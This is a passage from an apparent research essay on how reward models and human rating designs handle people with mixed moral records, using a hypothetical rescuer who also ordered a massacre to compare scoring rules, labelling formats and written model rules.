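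The paper reports accuracy 2.9 to 7.4 percent higher than that of earlier reward models. Adding labels of good, normal or bad changed average accuracy by less than one point. These tests measure how well the model ranks answers, not whether two peaks match two real groups of raters. The same peaks could appear if individual raters were torn or if raters were split into opposing groups.

### Three answers about the rescuer

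A reward model that keeps several scores still needs a rule for choosing between answers. Suppose raters give each of three answers about the rescuer two scores from 0 to 10, one for crediting the rescue and one for acknowledging the massacre. A eulogy gets 10 and 0, an indictment gets 0 and 10, and an account that covers both events briefly gets 4 and 4.

Turning several scores into one number is called scalarisation, and it is usually done with a weighted sum. HelpSteer2, for example, used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence to choose answers for further training. In the rescuer's case, suppose the rescue has weight *u* and the massacre has weight *v*, where neither is negative and at least one is above zero. The eulogy scores 10*u*, the indictment 10*v* and the full account 4*u* + 4*v*. The eulogy and the indictment average 5*u* + 5*v*, which is more than 4*u* + 4*v*,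 so at least one of them scores higher than the full account whatever the weights.

If a better full account scored 6 and 6, it would come first whenever the rescue had between 40 and 60 percent of the weight. A weighted sum fails when covering both sides lowers each score too much, which may happen when an answer has to be short.

| Rule | Eulogy | Indictment | Full account | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
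| Equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | Eulogy or indictment |
| 70% rescue, 30% massacre | 7 | 3 | 4 | Eulogy |
| Lower of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 4 | Full account |
| At least 3 for the massacre, then the highest rescue score | Excluded | 0 | 4 | Full account |
| One point for each score of at least 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Full account |

Weights that depend on the question don't solve the problem. ArmoRM's weights can't be negative, so the same argument applies to any one question. Such weights help if the user asks specifically about the rescue, since the rescue score should then count for more. ArmoRM also corrects each score for length, which might help the brief account, but only because it is brief. Later work still uses weighted combinations. For instance, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixes pairs of ArmoRM's scores to create preferences for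 training.

Taking the lower score picks the full account, but it would also prefer scores of 4 and 4 to scores of 10 and 3.9, although most readers would probably find the second answer better. Errors in the scores also put balanced answers at a disadvantage. If each score has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1, the lower of two scores whose true value is 4 will average about 3.4. For an answer with true scores of 10 and 4, the lower score would still average about 4.

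A minimum rule can also reward false accusations. The neighbour has never massacred anyone, so an honest answer about the neighbour might get 0 for acknowledging a massacre, while an answer that hinted at a hidden crime might get more. To prevent this, developers would have to give full marks for acknowledging harm when the person has done no serious harm.

A hard limit works if it applies to every answer. Dai and colleagues started with such a limit on harmfulness, but found it hard to guarantee in training and replaced it with a limit on the average. Suppose a language model writing about the rescuer must average at least 4 for facing the massacre and is otherwise trained to credit the rescue as much as possible. It could write the eulogy 60 percent of the time and the indictment 40 percent. It would then average 6 for the rescue and 4 for the massacre, which scores better than always writing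 the full account, but every user would get a one-sided answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states the limit on harm as a probabilistic constraint. This can give developers more confidence that a model meets its limit, but if the limit is on an average, a model could certainly meet it and still produce the mixture of eulogies and indictments.

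The last rule in the table resembles a rubric. It adds up points, but it can pick the full account because an answer earns nothing extra for exceeding the pass mark. The choice then depends on the pass mark. If an answer needed 5 to pass, the full account would get no points and the other two would get one each. For records like the rescuer's, a modest pass mark for each major deed seems better than a minimum rule, because the developer can still choose the most informative of the answers that pass.

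### Whether the scores stay separate

All these rules assume that raters judge the qualities separately. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.85 in HelpSteer and 0.94 in HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, either score would predict about 89 percent of the variation in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy mattered more in HelpSteer2 because nearly all its answers were coherent. Averaging several raters' scores may also have raised the correlation by removing random differences. If raters' scores for the rescue and the massacre were as closely correlated, collecting both would add little.

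The definitions may explain much of the overlap. HelpSteer2's guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", and correctness includes covering everything the user asked for. Helpfulness correlated much less with complexity (0.18) and verbosity (0.06). Raters can evidently separate some qualities, and they can look for the rescue and the massacre in the text as separate events. Still, a rater who admires the rescuer might score a eulogy generously on both.

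Reward models can inherit overlaps between scores from their data. The ArmoRM paper found that most of its objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so it subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each of the others to bring the correlation to zero. This removes one known bias, but developers would have to suspect any other bias before they could measure it.

Someone also has to choose which qualities to rate, and none of HelpSteer's five is fairness to the person described. A rater who knew about the massacre could mark a eulogy down for missing information, but the low score would look the same as one for several wrong dates. HelpSteer2's guidelines also count violence as unsafe content, so raters might mark a frank description of the massacre unsafe. Whether a developer adds "faces the massacre" to the list or leaves it out, they are making a moral choice about what a good answer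 should do.

Finally, most training methods still need one number to determine which answers to make more likely. Even in *Safe RLHF*, the language model maximises a weighted sum at any moment, and the limit works only by changing the weight λ. SteerLM is a partial exception, since it trains a model to match a requested set of scores. A developer could request high scores for both the rescue and the massacre without deciding how far a high score on one makes up for a low score on the other. In HelpSteer2's experiments, a newer version of SteerLM did best on MT Bench, with 8.28 compared with 8.13 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but other methods did better on other tests.

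*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) similarly treats HelpSteer2's five scores as adjustable targets instead of combining them in one fixed way. If a developer set the target for the rescuer at 10 and 10 and picked the closest answer, the full account would win, because it is about 8.5 points away and the other two are each 10 away. Distance from a target is also a single number, but a developer who has kept the original scores can later replace it with a weighted sum or a pass mark.

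## Ways of labelling a mixed record compared

A reward model can learn separate scores only if raters supplied them, so the developer's questions matter a lot. After raters read the full description of the rescuer, the developer could ask them only whether the rescuer is good or bad, or could ask for much more.

### Six designs

The table shows what the data might contain after one torn rater has answered under each of six designs.

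| Design | Data about the rescuer | Separates the rescuer from the bystander? | Separates torn raters from two camps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | Bad | Only if raters call the bystander good | No |
| Pairwise choice | Bystander better | Only through comparisons with other people | No |
| Choice with ties and strength | Tie, or bystander slightly better | Only through comparisons with other people | Mostly |
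| Separate ratings | Good 9, harm 9 | Yes | Partly |
| Labels for deeds, verdicts on named questions | Rescue: very good. Massacre: very bad. Trust with prisoners: no. Medal for the rescue: yes | Yes | Only if raters can answer "unsure" |
| Any of these, with the rater's identity and reason | Rater 14: bystander better. "The rescue was brave, but I can't get past the village." | Usually | Usually |

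Letting raters choose "slightly better" or "clearly better" as well as a tie makes it easier to tell opposing camps, whose members would mostly answer "clearly better", from torn raters, who would choose a tie or "slightly better". It still doesn't distinguish torn raters from indifferent ones. Rating the good and the harm separately does, and it lets developers calculate an ambivalence index, but it doesn't record which of the two a rater thinks matters more.

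Ratings of 9 and 9 would also fit many other people, such as a surgeon who saved dozens of patients and poisoned dozens of others. Labels for each deed record what the person did, and verdicts on named questions record what raters think follows from it. If nearly all raters would award the rescuer the medal but would not trust the rescuer with prisoners, a split over "Who is the better person?" probably came from the question's vagueness, but if they also split over the medal, they disagree about more than wording.

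A developer using any of the other designs can also keep raters' identities and reasons. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, comes close to doing this. Two crowdworkers and two experts compared each pair for helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall quality, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They also gave reasons for their preferences. Because the dataset keeps every person's label, *PLC-DPO* (2026) could sort the pairs into those with full agreement, a dissenting minority, or a tie as the most common answer.

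A developer can also use raters' identities to silence some of them. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that estimates how reliable each rater is and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable. On MultiPref, the method classed most raters as reliable and gave a minority less weight. In a dataset about the rescuer, that minority might include careless raters, but also the few who came from the village.

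### How strong a preference is

*ResponseRank* offers a way to use information about strength without assuming that everyone means the same thing by "clearly". It sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest within a group, such as one rater's answers, and trains the reward model to give the stronger ones larger gaps in score. Suppose a rater clearly prefers the neighbour to the thief and slightly prefers the neighbour to the bystander. If the model's gaps for these comparisons are *g*₁ and *g*₂, the probability it gives to that order is

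e^(*g*₁) / (e^(*g*₁) + e^(*g*₂) + 1) × e^(*g*₂) / (e^(*g*₂) + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. This comparison always ranks last, so training pushes the real gaps above zero. Gaps of 2 and 0.5, in that order, give a probability of 0.46, and reversing them gives 0.14, so training favours the first order.

The researchers tried three signs of preference strength on MultiPref. A reward model that used agreement among the four raters scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model did. It also matched the ordinary model's score with about 30 percent fewer comparisons. Using raters' own statements of slight or clear preference added only 0.6 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.414). Using the time raters took didn't help, perhaps because they were also filling in categories and writing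 reasons.

Judging the strength of a preference by how much raters agree would mislead in the rescuer's case, as win rates do, because it would treat three raters' horror and a fourth's equally firm admiration as a weak preference. The method also discards ties, which may be the most honest answer for a rater who is torn. Raters' own statements of how strong their preference is would at least show that none of the four found the choice close, though such statements barely improved the test score.

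### Checklists and graded scales

Some of the best evidence on response formats comes from people who rate AI-generated pictures and videos. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality of a picture into 61 yes-or-no questions and that of a video into 64. Raters gave consistent answers about 89 percent of the time. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an earlier dataset in which raters used graded scales and their agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was below 0.1. These results seem to favour many small yes-or-no questions over one large graded one.

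The contrast is misleading, though, because the 89 percent includes matches that would have happened by chance. *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the earlier dataset, also reports raw matches, which ranged from 57 to 91 percent across five qualities in the same trial. Kappa was below 0.1 for two of the qualities and reached 0.57 for another. For visual quality, raters matched 79 percent of the time but kappa was only 0.09, which can happen when most videos get the same score. For example, if two raters answered a yes-or-no question at random without watching the videos, and each said "yes" 90 percent of the time, they would agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of answers.

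Splitting a scale into binary questions also raises raw agreement automatically. A developer can replace a five-level scale with four questions on whether the item deserves at least a 2, at least a 3, at least a 4, and a 5. Two raters who give a 3 and a 4 disagree on the scale but agree on three of the four questions, or 75 percent. Xu and colleagues wrote their questions in much this way, starting from options that differed by degree.

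Graded scales can work well too. In *VideoScore2*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained 15 raters to score three qualities from 1 to 5, using a checklist and adding a short comment to each score. Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for chance, was between 0.78 and 0.92 in two trials of 30 videos. *MotionInsight* (2026) reports values of 0.68 to 0.80 for three graded scores. Clear instructions may matter as much as the format. Xu and colleagues gave raters more than ten examples for each judgment. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised unanimous agreement on yes-or-no judgments from 61 to 75 percent, and the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63 to 75 percent.

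Lian and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which the same five people did both tasks. They agreed 77 percent of the time when passing or failing single videos and 55 percent when comparing two. The comparisons apparently offered more than two answers, which would lower raw agreement, but kappa corrects for that and was still higher for single videos (0.49 against 0.35). Binary questions about one item at a time therefore seem to get more consistent answers than comparisons, at least for defects in videos. The test didn't include a graded scale.

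Agreement among raters isn't enough, however, because they could all mark the rescuer "bad" and the data would contain no trace of the sixty people who got away. *Learning What Matters* (2026) suggests how much an overall label can leave out. It covers 414,132 samples for training reward models that judge answers about images, each with an overall preference and judgments on three qualities. In about 36 percent of the samples, at least one of the three judgments didn't match the overall preference.

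A checklist about a person could ask whether they risked their life for others, whether they ordered the killing of unarmed people and whether they tried to repair the harm. Raters could check most of the answers against the description. *GenVideoLens* (2026), which reports a kappa of 0.68 for judgments about whether videos look authentic, allowed "not applicable" as well as yes and no. That option would suit the question about repairing harm, which doesn't apply to someone who has done none.

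Combining the answers into one score can flatten the record again. Xu and colleagues gave each question a weight and added up the weights of those answered "yes". In a checklist about a person, the rescue and the massacre could then cancel out. But when choosing training pairs, the researchers also required one picture or video to score at least as well as the other on every dimension. Under that rule, the rescuer ranks above a commander who ordered the same massacre and saved nobody, and below someone who carried out the same rescue and killed nobody. The rescuer and the bystander wouldn't form a training pair. This avoids inventing a preference between them, although the trained model will still give each of them a score.

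### Written rules

Developers could also write a rule for how a model should describe such people. The rule might require the model to state every major good and harmful deed, and to give an overall verdict only when a user asks for one. Anybody could read and criticise the rule, and it would cover thousands of people whom no rater had judged.

OpenAI says the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, told models to avoid steering users with an agenda. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists rules to assume an objective point of view, to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion, and not to lie. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz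 (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The rescuer would make a better example, because "objective" could mean either listing both deeds without comment or plainly calling the massacre a crime.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is the "final authority" on the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The company has also put rules about balance in Claude's system prompt, the instructions included in every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the rules required Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terminology and be able to express opposing views as convincingly as the people who hold them. On Anthropic's own test of even-handedness,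 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, compared with 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4.

These rules are about politics and only partly fit the rescuer's case. A model that took "neutral terminology" too far might call the massacre an "incident". It could still seem even-handed if it were equally vague about the other side's crimes.

Rules also leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from two preference datasets and had GPT-4o judge which answer better followed each of 21 principles. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. When they didn't conflict and at least one favoured an answer, human raters had still chosen the other answer in 28.9 percent of cases in one dataset and 14.4 percent in the other. Some of these disagreements may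 be due to GPT-4o's mistakes rather than the raters'.

The researchers also ranked the principles by which ones tended to take priority when they conflicted, and compared each model's ranking with the human raters'. In the first dataset, two reward models that they had trained on the raters' choices put 14 and 21 percent of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the raters. The figure was 35 percent for GPT-4o and 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3. A rule about respecting victims and a rule about being fair to the person described could easily conflict over the rescuer, and two models with the same rules might resolve the conflict differently. Developers would therefore need to test the rules on mixed records against some detailed human judgments.

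### Labels from models

When Anthropic announced Claude's new constitution, it reported that Claude uses the document to produce many kinds of synthetic training data. One of the four preference datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* contains scores from several reward models and none from people. If a model that writes labels has learned to treat the rescuer and the bystander alike, its labels will train the next model to do the same.

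Models can also change labels that people supplied. For VideoScore2, He and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 the raters' comments without their scores and had it score each video. They kept the human score if the two scores were within one point of each other and averaged them if they differed by two. If the scores differed by three or more, they repeated the scoring up to three times, and they eventually discarded fewer than 10 percent of entries. In a check of 14,853 scores, 32 percent matched exactly, 14 percent differed by two points and 3 percent by more. A second model then edited the written reasons to fit the final scores.

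This may be a sensible way to catch mistakes about blurry videos. But suppose a rater gave the rescuer 5 out of 5 for harm, and a model that had learned to call such people "complex" gave 3. The dataset would contain a 4, possibly with a softened reason. If the model gave 2 each time, the rescuer might not appear in the data.

Using several models may not help, since the ten models that judged people with two acts gave very similar ratings. However, models make detailed labels cheap. A developer could have a model rate good and harm separately, then compare a sample of its ratings with those of human raters. If the model gives the rescuer 9 for good and 9 for harm but treats the rescuer like the bystander in its overall verdicts, the developer can keep the separate ratings.

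### Whitewashing and false balance

Separate ratings for good and harm hide an atrocity less than a single overall score does. Every further rescue can raise an overall score and make a massacre harder to see, but a hundred more rescues would leave a separate 9 for harm unchanged. Admirers of somebody who ordered sixty killings could still quote that person's 9 for good. The massacre would also become harder to see if someone later added the ratings together or showed users only the favourable one.

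The objection is harder to answer when the harm paid for the good, as the slave trade paid for Edward Colston's philanthropy. Two independent ratings would credit him with generosity regardless of where the money came from. Labels for deeds can account for this if they include a question about how the deeds are connected. The rescuer's deeds are not connected in this way, since the massacre did not help get sixty people across the border.

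Separate ratings may also make very unequal amounts of good and harm look similar. On a scale that stops at 10, raters might give 9 for good and 10 for harm to someone who saved 60 people and had 60,000 killed, a thousand for each person saved. Developers can reduce this problem by storing the facts next to the ratings, including how many people each deed affected.

A model trained to find something on both sides might mention a war criminal's love of dogs alongside the crimes. Raters therefore need to be able to score the good close to zero, and a checklist for answers should cover whether they include each *major* deed, not whether they give the good and the harm equal space. This would be compatible with a rule to present opposing views. People can reasonably disagree about how to weigh the rescuer's two deeds, but a model shouldn't treat whether the massacre happened as a matter of opinion.

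### Tired raters and real people

Detailed questions take time. The raters for VisionReward gave about five million answers about 81,000 pictures and videos, or roughly 62 per item. Raters who faced that many questions about every chatbot response might get tired and start giving the same rating to everything, which would make the detailed data worse than a careful yes or no.

Most descriptions don't need detailed questions. Suppose a developer has 100,000 descriptions of people, of which 2 percent involve both great good and great harm. If raters first answer one question about whether a description contains both, and answer eight more only when it does, they give 100,000 + 2,000 × 8 = 116,000 answers. Asking all nine questions about every description would take 900,000 answers. Raters will overlook some mixed records at the first question, so the developer should also ask all nine about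 a random sample of the descriptions that raters marked as not mixed.

Collecting reasons could also take less work. *MotionInsight* had raters mark the causes of each fault by choosing from a set of options. It measured the similarity between two raters' choices by dividing the number of causes both chose by the number at least one chose, and the result was 0.61. Raters who judge the rescuer could likewise tick the deeds that influenced them and write a sentence only if something was missing. If one ticked the rescue and the massacre and another ticked only the massacre, their similarity would be 1/2.

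Scores for real people could also be misused. An employer, a government or an online mob could use a list of named people rated for harm, and a wrong entry could ruin somebody's reputation. Developers can avoid most of this risk by having raters judge people directly only when those people are invented, and judge only the answers when the subject is real. For example, a rater can record that an answer about Paul Aussaresses left out the torture in Algeria, which is useful for training, without giving Aussaresses himself a score.

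Raters also need protection. A rater who writes that the rescuer's militia killed their cousin gives the developer valuable context, but may also reveal who they are to people on the other side of the war. Developers can replace names with random codes, but a written reason may still identify the rater.

### Choosing a design

Nobody has compared these six designs on lives like the rescuer's, so most advice about when to use them is inference.

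| Purpose | Suitable design | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the clearer of two answers | Pairwise choice, with a tie button | Developers already use such comparisons widely |
| Checking that an answer covers a person's major deeds | Short checklist with "not applicable" | Inference from ratings of pictures and videos |
| Learning how people judge mixed lives | Separate ratings of good and harm, with each rater's reasons | Psychologists tested separate ratings on milder traits; the rest is inference |
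| Answering practical questions, such as whether to trust someone | Verdicts on named questions | Argument only |
| Describing people whom no rater has judged | Written rule with mixed records as examples | Developers use written rules; their effect on mixed records is inference |

The designs can also be combined. For a chatbot, raters might first compare two answers about a general in the usual way, then use a checklist to mark which of his major deeds each answer covers. Together, the two records would show whether raters preferred an answer that left out a massacre.
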